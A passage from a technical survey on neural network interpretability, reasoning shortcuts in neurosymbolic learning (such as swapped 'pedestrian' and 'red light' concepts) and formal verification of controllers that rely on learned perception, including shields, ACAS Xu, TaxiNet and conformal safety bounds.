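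Each circuit explains only one narrow behaviour of the model. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues consider it infeasible to train frontier models this way. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

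In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) searched ordinary models for the part of a given size that best approximates the full model's output. A small part, mostly from the early layers, was enough to reproduce the most likely next words. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a short account of typical behaviour, but such an account could miss dangerous outputs, which may well be unlikely.

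### Replacement models

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applies a different method to existing models at Anthropic. It replaces the blocks of neurons in each layer with a trained substitute called a cross-layer transcoder and leaves the attention parts unchanged. The transcoder consists of features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept, and only about a hundred are active for each token (a word or word fragment).

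In an 18-layer model, the best substitute gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test prompts were harder than average, because the researchers used only those where the original was right but less than 80% confident. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) repeats the figure without mentioning this condition. On a narrower set of prompts, *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The two figures are a poor guide to which substitute is better, because fidelity depends so much on the choice of inputs.

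For a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues can make the match with the original model exact by adding error terms for whatever the features missed. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that these terms absorb every failure. Fidelity is therefore 100% by construction, however poor the features are. Ameisen and colleagues warn that the original model may still use a different mechanism. When they changed individual features to test their account, the model mostly reacted as predicted.

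The account is a graph showing which features influenced which. Removing the less important parts makes the graph about ten times smaller and reduces the amount of behaviour it explains by 20%, but it often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

Many papers report a replacement score. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines its version as the fraction of influence from input to output that passes through features. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a score of about 0.8 for two small open models, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports 0.617 for its best design over 100 prompts. The score does not measure fidelity, so 0.8 does not mean that the substitute gives the same answer as the original network 80% of the time.

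Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, question whether transcoder features belong to the model. They kept only the most active of the original neurons and added a small trained correction, which matched the model's output probabilities better than transcoders did. In late layers, over half of all transcoder feature activity came from features that closely copied a single neuron. The other features varied more between training runs, so they do worse on the 1995 criterion of consistency. But transcoders were much better at isolating specific concepts. In a search for detectors of particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did.

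## Correct answers from wrongly learned concepts

People name a transcoder feature after looking at what it responds to, but in a neurosymbolic system the names usually come first. Somebody writes "pedestrian" into a rule, and a neural network has to learn which pictures show one. Often the pictures aren't labeled for pedestrians, and training corrects only the system's final answers. The network can then learn to produce right answers while applying "pedestrian" to something else.

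Evans and Grefenstette came across this when they connected ∂ILP to images of handwritten digits. In most of these experiments, a frozen classifier with 98% accuracy processed the images first, and ∂ILP usually learned sensible rules from its output. For even numbers, ∂ILP defined "even" and "odd" in terms of each other, starting from zero. For "less than", it still worked when they removed 70% of the possible digit pairs from the training data, while an ordinary neural network did worse the more pairs they removed.

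In a further series of experiments, they discarded the classifier's last step, which decides what digit an image shows, and trained a new one together with the rules. When the task was to recognise zero, the system separated zeros from the other digits but didn't tell the other digits apart. When the task was to say whether two images show the same digit, it might read every 1 as a 2 and every 2 as a 1. Any one-to-one renaming of the ten digits solves that task equally well, and only one of the 3,628,800 possible renamings labels every digit correctly.

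In the strangest solution, for "predecessor", the system read the image of n as 9 − n and then used "successor" to compute the answer. Given images of 4 and 3, for example, it should answer yes because 3 comes just before 4. It reads them as 5 and 6, and answers yes because 6 comes just after 5. The reversed digits and the reversed rule cancel out for every pair. Evans and Grefenstette found such results intriguing because they show how arbitrary the link between symbols and concepts is. They should also worry an auditor, because the rule is short and readable but means the opposite of what it appears to mean.

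### A pedestrian read as a red light

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, study solutions of this kind, which they call reasoning shortcuts. People in this field use "concepts" for the predicates that a network has to recognise. The main example is a car with two rules:

```
stop ← pedestrian
stop ← red_light
```

If the network reads pedestrians as red lights and red lights as pedestrians, the car still stops exactly when it should. No training picture can reveal the mistake, even if the data cover every possible combination. Now engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency:

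```
stop ← pedestrian
stop ← red_light, not emergency
```

| The picture shows | Network with swapped concepts reports | Car | Ambulance in an emergency, correct concepts | Ambulance in an emergency, swapped concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | neither | go | go | go |
| a red light | a pedestrian | stop | go | stop |
| a pedestrian | a red light | stop | stop | go |
| both | both | stop | stop | stop |

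The ambulance waits at red lights and drives at people because it has swapped the two concepts. Its engineers could still give a valid one-line proof that it always stops when "pedestrian" holds. The car's explanations are also wrong, even when it drives correctly. If it stopped for a woman on a crossing, its explanation would be a red light.

### How many readings fit the answers

Formally, a reasoning shortcut is a way of assigning probabilities to concepts that fits the training answers as well as possible but differs from the true concepts. Marconato and colleagues show how to count the shortcuts that give each true combination of concepts one definite reading:

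```
α(g) = the concepts that the network reports when the true ones are g
β(c) = the answer that the rules give for concepts c

readings that fit = number of mappings α for which
                    β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data
```

The car can face four situations, and the network could report any of four combinations for each, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings. The network must report a clear road correctly, because only that combination lets the car go. The other three situations all mean "stop", so the network can report any of those three combinations for each of them. This leaves 3³ = 27 mappings that always give the right action, of which 26 are shortcuts. One shortcut is the swap, and another reports a red light in all three "stop" situations.

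If the training data contain every combination of concepts, each answer that M combinations lead to multiplies the number of mappings that fit the data by Mᴹ. For example, if the concepts are three bits and the answer is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, four combinations lead to each answer, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 mappings fit. This count assumes that the true concepts can be recovered from the image, that the rules give one answer for each combination, and that the network can learn any mapping.

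Researchers have since studied when only one mapping fits. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, describes He and Li's 2025 result that a task is learnable from its answers exactly when the constraints have a single solution. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints, such as the interchangeable roles of "pedestrian" and "red light" in the car's rules. According to the overview, ruling out every swap of two values that leaves all answers unchanged is necessary but not sufficient for a single solution, and a logic solver can determine whether a given set of constraints has only one.

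### Three systems on digit tasks

The count shows what can go wrong but not how often it does. Marconato and colleagues tested three systems that use logic in different ways:

- DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all combinations of concepts that lead to an answer. If a picture has a red light with probability 0.9 and a pedestrian with probability 0.2, independently, the car stops with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. Answers that break the rules get probability zero.
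- Logic Tensor Networks turn the rules into a formula with a degree of truth between 0 and 1, and training raises that degree. To make a prediction, the system takes the most likely concepts and picks the answer that best satisfies the formula.
- The semantic loss is a penalty during training for concepts that are inconsistent with the right answer. A neural layer then predicts the answer by itself, so the rules play no part after training.

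In the simplest experiments, the three-bit puzzle and the addition of two digit images, the training data contained every combination of concepts. Marconato and colleagues trained each system repeatedly until they had 30 models that fitted the answers almost perfectly, then checked the concepts those models had learned. On the three-bit puzzle, every model of every system had learned a shortcut. On addition, shortcuts appeared in 96.7% of models for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for the semantic loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks.

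When the systems had to process each bit or digit separately, the share fell to zero in all six cases. A network that sees both digits at once can output them in the wrong order without changing the sum, and separate processing prevents this. The perfect result for bits may be partly due to using three of them. If a single network reads every bit and swaps 0 and 1, the answer is wrong for three bits but still right for two. The overview counts this swap as the only shortcut for two bits under this restriction.

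Separate processing wasn't enough when the training data left out most combinations. In a task called MNIST-EvenOdd, the systems saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A sum of 12 can come from 4 and 8 or from 3 and 9, so a network can read even digits as odd and odd digits as even. In this table, the first number in each cell is the F1 score for the sums and the second is the score for the digits:

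| Added to ordinary training | DeepProbLog | Logic Tensor Networks | Semantic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 85.1 / 0.1 | 98.1 / 0.3 | 99.3 / 0.2 |
| reconstruction of the image | 79.8 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.1 |
| entropy term | 98.1 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 | 99.4 / 0.1 |
| digit labels | 84.9 / 0.1 | 98.1 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 21.5 |
| reconstruction and digit labels | 84.0 / 1.9 | 98.1 / 0.2 | 99.3 / 61.5 |
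| entropy term and digit labels | 91.9 / 88.0 | 98.2 / 98.6 | 99.4 / 41.5 |
| all three | 95.4 / 96.2 | 98.1 / 98.5 | 99.5 / 47.2 |

The entropy term rewards a network for using all ten digits about equally often. Reconstruction rewards it for reporting enough to redraw the image.

Guessing would get about one digit in ten right. A digit score near zero is far worse than that, so these networks had learned a consistent and almost completely wrong reading. Marconato and colleagues chose the training settings by how well each system predicted the sums, which is normal practice. Anyone who did the same without checking the digits would have been pleased with a score of 98 or 99 on the sums.

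No single addition solved the problem. Combining digit labels with the entropy term worked well for two of the systems but left the semantic loss at 41.5, probably because its separate neural layer gives it more freedom.

All three systems agree on what the rules imply once the concepts are certain, so they share the same definite shortcuts. A different reasoning method can therefore make a shortcut less likely, but it can't make one impossible unless it also restricts what the network can output. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) ties each output of the network to exactly one logical statement. It reports significantly fewer shortcuts than with methods that pass on soft probabilities, though only on variants of the digit tasks.

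### Real driving scenes

BDD-OIA contains frames from real driving scenes. The system must decide which of four actions are allowed: move forward, stop, turn left or turn right. The rules use 21 yes-or-no concepts and include constraints such as "the road is clear exactly when there is no obstacle". Marconato and colleagues used DeepProbLog here because it was the only one of the three methods that guarantees answers consistent with the rules.

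| Method | F1 score, actions | F1 score, concepts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| with the entropy term | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| with both | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| perception trained only on concept labels, then frozen | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| CBM-AUC, a neural model without the rules | 70.8 | 62.1 |

Concept labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the action score by about 3. Anyone who compared only the action scores in the first and third rows would choose the model with the worse concepts. For some actions, the model without concept labels predicted the same combination of concepts whatever the scene showed. Its answers still always obeyed the traffic rules, because the guarantee covers only whether an answer fits the predicted concepts.

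Shortcuts explain only part of the shortfall. Even the network trained on concept labels alone scored 60.3, so these concepts are hard to recognise even when they are taught directly. Some labels were also wrong. In many scenes where the car could turn left, the annotators had marked the concepts needed for that conclusion as absent, and every version of DeepProbLog learned to do the same.

Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2024), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts*, built rsbench to make such comparisons easier. It contains arithmetic and logic puzzles and driving tasks, including a new set of computer-generated traffic scenes. For most tasks, a generator can produce test data with combinations that never occurred in training, where wrong concepts do the most harm. In one puzzle, the system sees images of four digits and must report twice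 the first plus the second, and the third plus the fourth. For 2, 2, 3 and 4, the correct answers are 6 and 7. The system can give these answers even if it reads every 3 as a 4 and every 4 as a 3, and the mistake shows only in another equation where swapping the two digits changes the answer.

The suite also includes countrss, a program that estimates the number of shortcuts before training. It writes each possible mapping as a table of zeros and ones, encodes the requirement that all answers be right as a logical formula, and uses a solver to estimate how many tables satisfy it. The program assumes that the system processes concepts separately, because otherwise the formula would be far too large for today's solvers. It also requires a list of the true combinations that occur in the training data.

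Bortolotti and colleagues conclude that learning good concepts is far from solved for both neurosymbolic and purely neural models. Their suite measures how many different concepts a model merges into one, but this measure can't detect a clean swap, in which the model exchanges concepts without merging any. Detecting a swap directly requires concept labels, at least for the test data.

### When the system learns the rules as well

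The car's rules were correct and fixed, and only its concepts were wrong. For "predecessor", however, ∂ILP learned both reversed digits and a reversed rule. The overview calls such cases joint reasoning shortcuts, and there can be vastly more of them than ordinary reasoning shortcuts.

Shortcuts also affect concept bottleneck models, which involve no logic. In these models, one network predicts named concepts and a second part, usually a simple weighted sum, predicts the answer from them. People like these models because each answer comes with the concepts behind it. Suppose such a model must say whether the sum of two digits is odd, and the training pairs are even-even, odd-odd and odd-even. If it reports 1 for an odd digit and 0 for an even one, it can subtract the second number from the first and be right on every training pair. Given an even digit followed by an odd one, however, it answers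 −1 instead of 1. The model predicts the concepts perfectly but learns the wrong rule, so concept labels alone can't rule out joint shortcuts.

Information leakage is a related fault. A bottleneck model usually passes on a number between 0 and 1 for each concept, and this number can carry more information than the concept's name suggests. Suppose a model outputs 0.95 for "pedestrian" when the road is dry and 0.75 when it is wet. Both round to 1, so an auditor who checks the concept against photographs finds no errors. But the second part of the model can use the difference to set how early the car brakes. The weather then influences the decision, but the explanation includes only the pedestrian. Rounding each concept to 0 or 1 before the next step would prevent this, and any drop in accuracy would show how much the model had relied on the extra information. Several rounded concepts could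 still encode hidden information together if nobody checked what each one means.

### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues call this the only general, sure way to avoid shortcuts, but it takes a lot of work. In the worst case, someone must label every combination of concepts, since a flexible network can fit the labelled ones and still get the rest wrong. With 21 yes-or-no concepts, there are 2²¹, or about 2.1 million, combinations, though the rules exclude some. Choosing which examples to label can greatly reduce the number of labels needed.

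*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) tries to reduce shortcuts using only a few labelled examples per concept. The network converts each image into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists over a concept's labelled examples becomes its prototype. A new image gets the concept whose prototype is closest. The researchers show that this greatly reduces the number of definite shortcuts if images of the same concept form clearly separate clusters. This condition is plausible for digits but less so for a concept like "the road is clear".

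A second task with the same concepts can also help. Marconato and colleagues trained systems on three pairs of digits. Systems that learned only to add had digit scores of about zero, those that learned only to multiply scored between 37.6 and 78.1, and those that learned both together scored between 98.3 and 99.8. This requires a second set of answers and the work of finding a task that separates the right concepts.

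Finding an extra task that rules out every wrong reading can be harder than it looks. The overview gives an example where the training data has only two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. If the network reads each image separately, ten readings fit the first sum and six fit the second, giving 60 combinations. The overview claims that also training the network on the products, 20 and 6, leaves only the correct one. This is a mistake, because swapping 4 and 5 changes neither the sum nor the product, and the same is true of 2 and 3, so four combinations remain. The overview's suggestion of adding two more training sums, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, does work, and it needs no new task. These sums determine how the network must read 5, then 4 and 3, and finally 2.

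Pairs of identical digits also matter in a theorem from 2023 that the overview explains. It applies when one network reads k independent images separately and a row of identical digits gives a different answer for each digit. Sums meet this condition, but the two-bit puzzle does not, since two 0s and two 1s both give 0. Under the condition, the error on concepts is at most of the order of

```
(error on answers)^(1/k)
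```

Ignoring constant factors, an error of 0.01% on the answers limits the error on digits to about 1% when each sum has two images, but only to about 10% when it has four. So even where learning from answers is bound to succeed eventually, high accuracy on long sums is weak evidence of high accuracy on single digits.

Reconstruction needs no labels, but it requires training a second network to redraw the input. It can prevent a system from merging different digits into one, since a merged digit doesn't determine which image to draw, but it can't prevent a swap because the second network learns the swapped names. Redrawing a street scene from a list of concepts is also very hard. Marconato and Teso (2023) had already discussed the limits of both reconstruction and concept labels in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, and *Right for the Right Reasons* adds that reconstruction and the entropy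 term fail on the harder tasks in rsbench.

Processing objects separately also needs no extra answers, and it can be very effective. If one network saw only traffic lights and another only people, just one of the car's 27 readings would remain. But a person or another program must first divide the picture into the right pieces. Object detectors can do this for street scenes, though they introduce errors of their own.

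People can sometimes add a rule instead. If the car's engineers state that a red and a green light never appear together, then reading a pedestrian as a red light breaks that rule whenever the picture also contains a green light. This takes little effort where experts know a suitable rule. The arithmetic task has no such rule to add, because any further constraint would change what addition means.

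The overview lists results on BDD-OIA for four remedies: concept labels, prototypes, the entropy term, and a method that infers plausible concepts from the answers. None of them prevented all shortcuts on that dataset.

### Making a system doubt the right concepts

When the data fit more than one meaning of a concept, a system could report high uncertainty about that concept. Ordinary systems don't, and often assign very high confidence to badly learned concepts. BEARS, a method from 2024, trains several networks and rewards them for finding different solutions that all fit the answers. One network might label pedestrians as red lights, while another labels red lights as pedestrians. Averaging their predictions gives high uncertainty about both concepts and low uncertainty about green lights, on which the networks agree.

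According to the overview, five to ten networks are enough in practice. That is still five to ten times as many networks to train and run, and the shortcuts remain. The main benefit is that people can distrust the uncertain concepts or label them first, which takes fewer labels than choosing examples by an ordinary system's uncertainty. Agreement between the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, since they may all have learned the same wrong meaning for a concept.

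A single network of the usual kind can't do the same. Suppose it sees a 1 and a 0 in the two-bit puzzle, and the data don't determine whether it has the two digits the wrong way round. It should give probability 0.5 each to "1 and 0" and "0 and 1". But most systems treat concepts as independent to keep the arithmetic manageable. With 0.5 for each bit, they also give 0.25 to "0 and 0" and 0.25 to "1 and 1", which lead to the wrong answer. Training on the answers therefore pushes the network towards one confident reading. NeSyDM, a method from 2026, avoids this with a single network that fills in the concepts step by step, so later ones can depend on earlier ones. According to the overview, its uncertainty estimates are as good as those of BEARS or better.

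### Pretrained models as labellers

A large vision-language model trained on huge numbers of captioned pictures has already learned, to some extent, what "pedestrian" refers to. If people use it unchanged to label concepts, it serves the same role as ∂ILP's frozen classifier. Nobody is adjusting it to make the final answers correct, so training for those answers can't teach it to swap pedestrians and red lights. This advantage disappears if people then train it on those answers alone, because every mapping from pictures to concepts that fitted the answers before still fits them.

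Marconato, Morettin and colleagues expect pretraining to help in somewhat the same way as concept labels and training on many tasks, but they urge caution. They cite two 2025 studies in which pretrained models failed to identify some basic visual concepts, though newer models may well do better. They also describe 2025 work on "symbol hallucinations", in which language models that had to produce both the concepts and a program for a task sometimes invented badly defined concepts and still scored well. In that setting the model chooses the vocabulary, labels the input and writes the rules, so there is no fixed rule to count mappings against. Whether pretrained models learn reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense is still unknown.

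## Verified controllers that depend on learned perception

A network that learns "pedestrian" only from final answers may associate the word with the wrong thing. Training on labelled pictures largely prevents this, but the network will still miss some pedestrians. The same problem arises when engineers prove that a controller always acts safely, but the controller relies on a camera and a neural network to detect what is around it.

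### How a shield finds the safe actions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues place a verified program called a shield between a learning agent and its surroundings. The agent can be any black box. The shield blocks only actions that could lead to a violation of the specification.

One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out at any time. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Alshiekh and colleagues write this in linear temporal logic, which adds time to ordinary logic. G means "at every step from now on" and X means "at the next step":

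```
G (level > 0)
G (level < 100)
G (open and X close → XX close and XXX close)
G (close and X open → XX open and XXX open)
```

The third line requires that a valve that closes in the next second stays closed for the two seconds after that.

The shield also needs an abstract model of the tank, which here consists of little more than the possible flows. A program combines the model and the specification into a game with 602 states. One player sets the valve, and an opponent chooses any flows that the model allows. The program finds every state from which the first player can always avoid a violation, whatever flows the opponent chooses. An action is safe if it always leads to one of these states.

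Anyone can check the result by hand. Opening the valve commits the tank to three seconds of inflow, or up to 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. An alarm at 99 litres would come too late. After the valve closes, the tank can lose 3 litres before the valve may open again, so the shield keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres.

The proof assumes that the real tank behaves as the model allows and that the labelling function, here the water gauge, is correct. If the gauge shows 90 litres when the tank holds 96, the shield allows the valve to open. The tank can then be full two seconds later and overflow, even though the proof is still valid.

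In the experiments, the labels were correct because they came from the simulator. One experiment used *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which the player controls a submarine. The agent received only images of the screen, while the shield received the submarine's depth, oxygen and number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A real submarine can measure depth and oxygen with gauges, but a car has to infer the presence of pedestrians from sensor data.

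### One missed hazard in a thousand

Suppose a vehicle has a perfect shield and a detector that misses one hazard in 1,000. After a miss, the shield receives the label "road clear" and lets the vehicle drive on. In the worst case, every miss causes an accident. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one in n encounters is

```
1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ
```

Even if misses are not independent, the chance of at least one is at most n × 0.001, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. The last column shows extreme correlation, where the detector misses either every hazard on a trip or none.

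| Hazards on the trip | Chance of a miss, independent errors | Upper limit for any errors | Chance of a miss, all or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 100% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 100% | 0.1% |

Both cases average one miss per thousand hazards. Correlation can therefore make most trips safer, but the vehicle misses every hazard on a bad trip.

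Correlated errors also make redundancy less effective. If two cameras each miss one hazard in a thousand and their errors are independent, both will miss the same hazard only one time in a million. But if the errors come from low sun that blinds both cameras, the pair still misses one in a thousand. Similarly, ten successive frames of the same pedestrian don't provide ten independent chances to detect them.

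An average miss rate can also hide dangerous conditions. If 1% of hazards occur in fog, and the detector misses 10% of those but catches every hazard in clear conditions, its overall miss rate is one in 1,000. But a vehicle in a foggy harbour has a 65% chance of missing at least one of its first ten hazards.

To keep the chance of any miss below 0.1% over 1,000 hazards, however the misses are correlated, the detector may miss at most one hazard in a million. Showing this by testing, with 95% confidence, would take about three million independent hazards without a miss, and further proofs about the shield would change neither the required miss rate nor the amount of testing.

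### ACAS Xu and its five inputs

ACAS Xu advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The networks in its prototype take five numbers that describe the position, direction and speed of two aircraft. They return a score for each of five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. People can write safety requirements for these networks as ranges of numbers, such as a requirement that the network never advises "no turn needed" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

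*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could check such requirements on networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could handle. These checks are difficult mainly because each neuron returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a solver that considers both cases for each of 300 neurons faces 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that this exponential growth limits the size of the networks that such solvers can verify. Reluplex reduces the work by splitting a neuron into its two cases only when necessary.

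The prototype has 45 networks, and researchers check ten properties. Four apply to all the networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 checks. In the original experiments, the checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

Each property concerns a single piece of advice, but whether two aircraft stay apart also depends on how they respond. The sensors that supply the five numbers can also be wrong, though engineers can allow for this in the proof. If the measured distance is accurate to within 50 metres, they can check that a property holds for every distance within 50 metres of it. This is possible because distance has a definition that doesn't depend on the network.

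### TaxiNet and pictures of a runway

TaxiNet steers an aircraft along a runway or taxiway using pictures from a camera on its wing. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error, which is the angle between its direction and the line. A simple formula then sets the steering angle:

```
steering angle = −0.74 × distance from centre line − 0.44 × heading error
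```

The main requirement, that the aircraft stay on the runway, is easy to state in terms of its true position. But a proof about the network must also specify which images it covers. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, point out that this requires defining all images that "look like a runway", which nobody has done. They shrank the images to 8 × 16 pixels, but with 256 shades of grey there are still about 10³⁰⁸ possible images, nearly all of them noise.

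Katz and colleagues instead used a generator, a network trained to produce realistic images. It takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as where the dashes of the centre line appear. They joined the generator to the controller to form a network with four inputs instead of 128. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, calculated the range of steering angles in each cell, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. They proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error of less than 10 degrees gets close to the centre within 16 seconds and stays there.

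The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce. The generator learned from 10,000 flight-simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway, and Katz and colleagues left other weather and times of day to future work. One generator they tried seemed to produce only images taken between the dashes on the runway. A proof using this generator would be just as valid but cover fewer real situations.

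To detect such gaps, they measured how closely the generator could reproduce each training image. This measure shows whether the generator has left out parts of the training data, but it can't detect conditions missing from the training data itself, such as snow. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) still found no established way to describe mathematically the range of real images a system might encounter.

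Another method replaces the camera and the network with a table of error rates, known as a probabilistic abstraction. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) credits the method to Păsăreanu and colleagues. For TaxiNet, the table has 15 rows, one for each combination of five distance ranges and three heading ranges. Each row records how often the network reports each combination when the aircraft's true position and heading match that row. With the table and a model of the aircraft's motion, a program can calculate the chance that the aircraft leaves the runway within a given number of steps.

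This calculation treats each error as an independent random draw from the row for the aircraft's true position. If a wet patch causes the same error in ten successive frames, the calculated probability can be badly wrong.

Engineers can also make a proof depend on an assumption and check that assumption while the system runs. For example, they might prove that the aircraft stays on the runway as long as its estimated position is never more than a metre off. A monitor can't measure this error directly because it has no access to the true position, so it relies on warning signs such as unfamiliar images or disagreement with another sensor. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes run-time monitors as promising because safety measures taken before deployment are often insufficient for learned perception. But a monitor can miss problems, and its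 errors may be correlated with those of the network it monitors.

### What neural-network verifiers can handle

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a contest in which seven tools tried to prove or refute properties of trained networks. Each set of problems had a total limit of six hours. These are some of the tasks:

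| Networks | Parameters | Property to prove | Time limit per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | the ten safety properties | 116 seconds |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | all points in a box around a sentence's paraphrases get the same class | 20 seconds |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | changing each colour value by up to 1/255 doesn't change the label | 100 seconds |
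| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | small pixel changes don't change the label | 480 seconds |
| Photo classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5 to 3.8 million | small pixel changes don't change the label | 100 seconds |

Another task reused the TaxiNet controller with its generator attached. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but a network's inclusion does not mean that any tool could verify it. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 checks in the main track, proving 1,493 and finding counterexamples to the other 1,082.

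The tools can be wrong. In the main scoring, the organisers penalised three of the seven tools for incorrect results or missing counterexamples. Some counterexamples worked on one computer but failed on another because of rounding. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that others can check.

Most of the image tasks ask for local robustness around a given picture x:

```
for every picture x′ whose colour values are all within ε of those in x:
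label(x′) = label(x)
```

A network can be robust without labeling pictures correctly. For example, a network that labels every picture "road clear" is perfectly robust. The two vision transformers in the competition classified only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly.

A specification can instead give the correct label for a particular picture. A proof can then show that the network classifies that picture and its close neighbours correctly, but someone has to label the picture first, and the proof does not cover pictures of other pedestrians. The neighbourhood can be tiny. In one task, it allowed the camera to move by only about a hundredth of a millimetre. Robustness is useful against sensor noise and small deliberate changes, but it cannot replace a definition of "pedestrian".

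Verifying a property across every possible state is feasible for much smaller systems. One set of tasks required proving that a controller's safety certificate holds throughout its state space. Those networks had between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters, and each state consisted of two to six numbers.

### Bounding the error without defining a runway

To prove that the aircraft stays on the runway, engineers only need to know how far the network's estimates can be from the truth. They can measure this wherever they know the aircraft's true position, so they may not need to define what a runway looks like.

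A perception contract states such a limit. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it as a function that takes the true state and returns a set of possible estimates. The set must contain the network's estimate, at least in a specified part of the environment. For example, a contract might state that in daylight, within 5 metres of the centre line, the estimated distance is within half a metre of the true one. Engineers then prove that the controller is safe for every estimate the contract allows, and test separately whether the network satisfies the contract.

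*Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies this method to an aircraft landing on a runway and a drone flying through gates, and obtains contracts with explicit conditions on the vehicle's state and its surroundings. The method can also find conditions that may make the system unsafe, such as a low sun. A controller in operation has only the estimate, not the true state, so *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) instead presents a method that learns how large the error might be for a given estimate.

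Conformal prediction provides a statistical limit and works with almost any classifier. To get sets that contain the true state 99% of the time, engineers proceed roughly as follows:

1. They collect labelled images that the network has never trained on, called calibration data.
2. They record the probability that the network gives to the true state in each image.
3. They choose a cut-off that 99% of these probabilities reach.
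4. For a new image, they report every state whose probability reaches the cut-off.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines these sets with a shield that allows an action only if it is safe in every reported state. If an image could come from either side of the centre line, the shield might forbid both turns. Sometimes the shield allows no action at all, and the system could then stop or alert a human operator.

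In tests of the method on a simulated robot that follows a taxiway, raising the confidence level made failures rarer. It also produced larger sets of states, so the robot got stuck more often.

Scarbro and colleagues also proved a limit on the chance of failure over n steps for systems with perfect perception that never get stuck:

```
chance of failure ≤ 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ
```

Here λ is the highest risk that the shield accepts for a single action. The lowest value used in the experiments was 0.1. Over 30 steps, the formula then limits the chance of failure only to 95.8%, which is a very weak guarantee even with perfect perception.

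They left the corresponding guarantee for imperfect perception to future work. One obstacle is that the shield changes where the robot goes, so calibration images from an unshielded robot may not represent the images a shielded robot receives.

### What the 2026 shield guarantees

Scarbro and Mangal address this obstacle by estimating error rates separately for each true state. A shield may change how often an aircraft is near the edge of the taxiway, but it doesn't change how often the network misreads a picture taken there. Because the data are limited, they calculate an interval for each error rate. At every step, the shield allows an action only if that action is safe with probability at least β under every belief about the aircraft's position that fits these intervals and the history so far.

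The intervals contain the true error rates with a confidence that the engineers choose. If they do, then

```
chance of staying safe for H steps ≥ (β × γ)ᴴ
```

Here γ is the minimum chance that the system stays safe after an action that is right for its true position. It was 1 in all the experiments. The highest β they tried was 0.95, which guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe over TaxiNet's 20 steps. Guaranteeing 99% would require a β of about 0.9995. The real chance can be much higher than the guarantee.

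Scarbro and Mangal compared their shield with the conformal one on the same TaxiNet model, using perception data from the 2025 simulation. These are the results when each shield used the setting that gave it the fewest failures:

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Intervals for each state | 32% | 46% | 22% |

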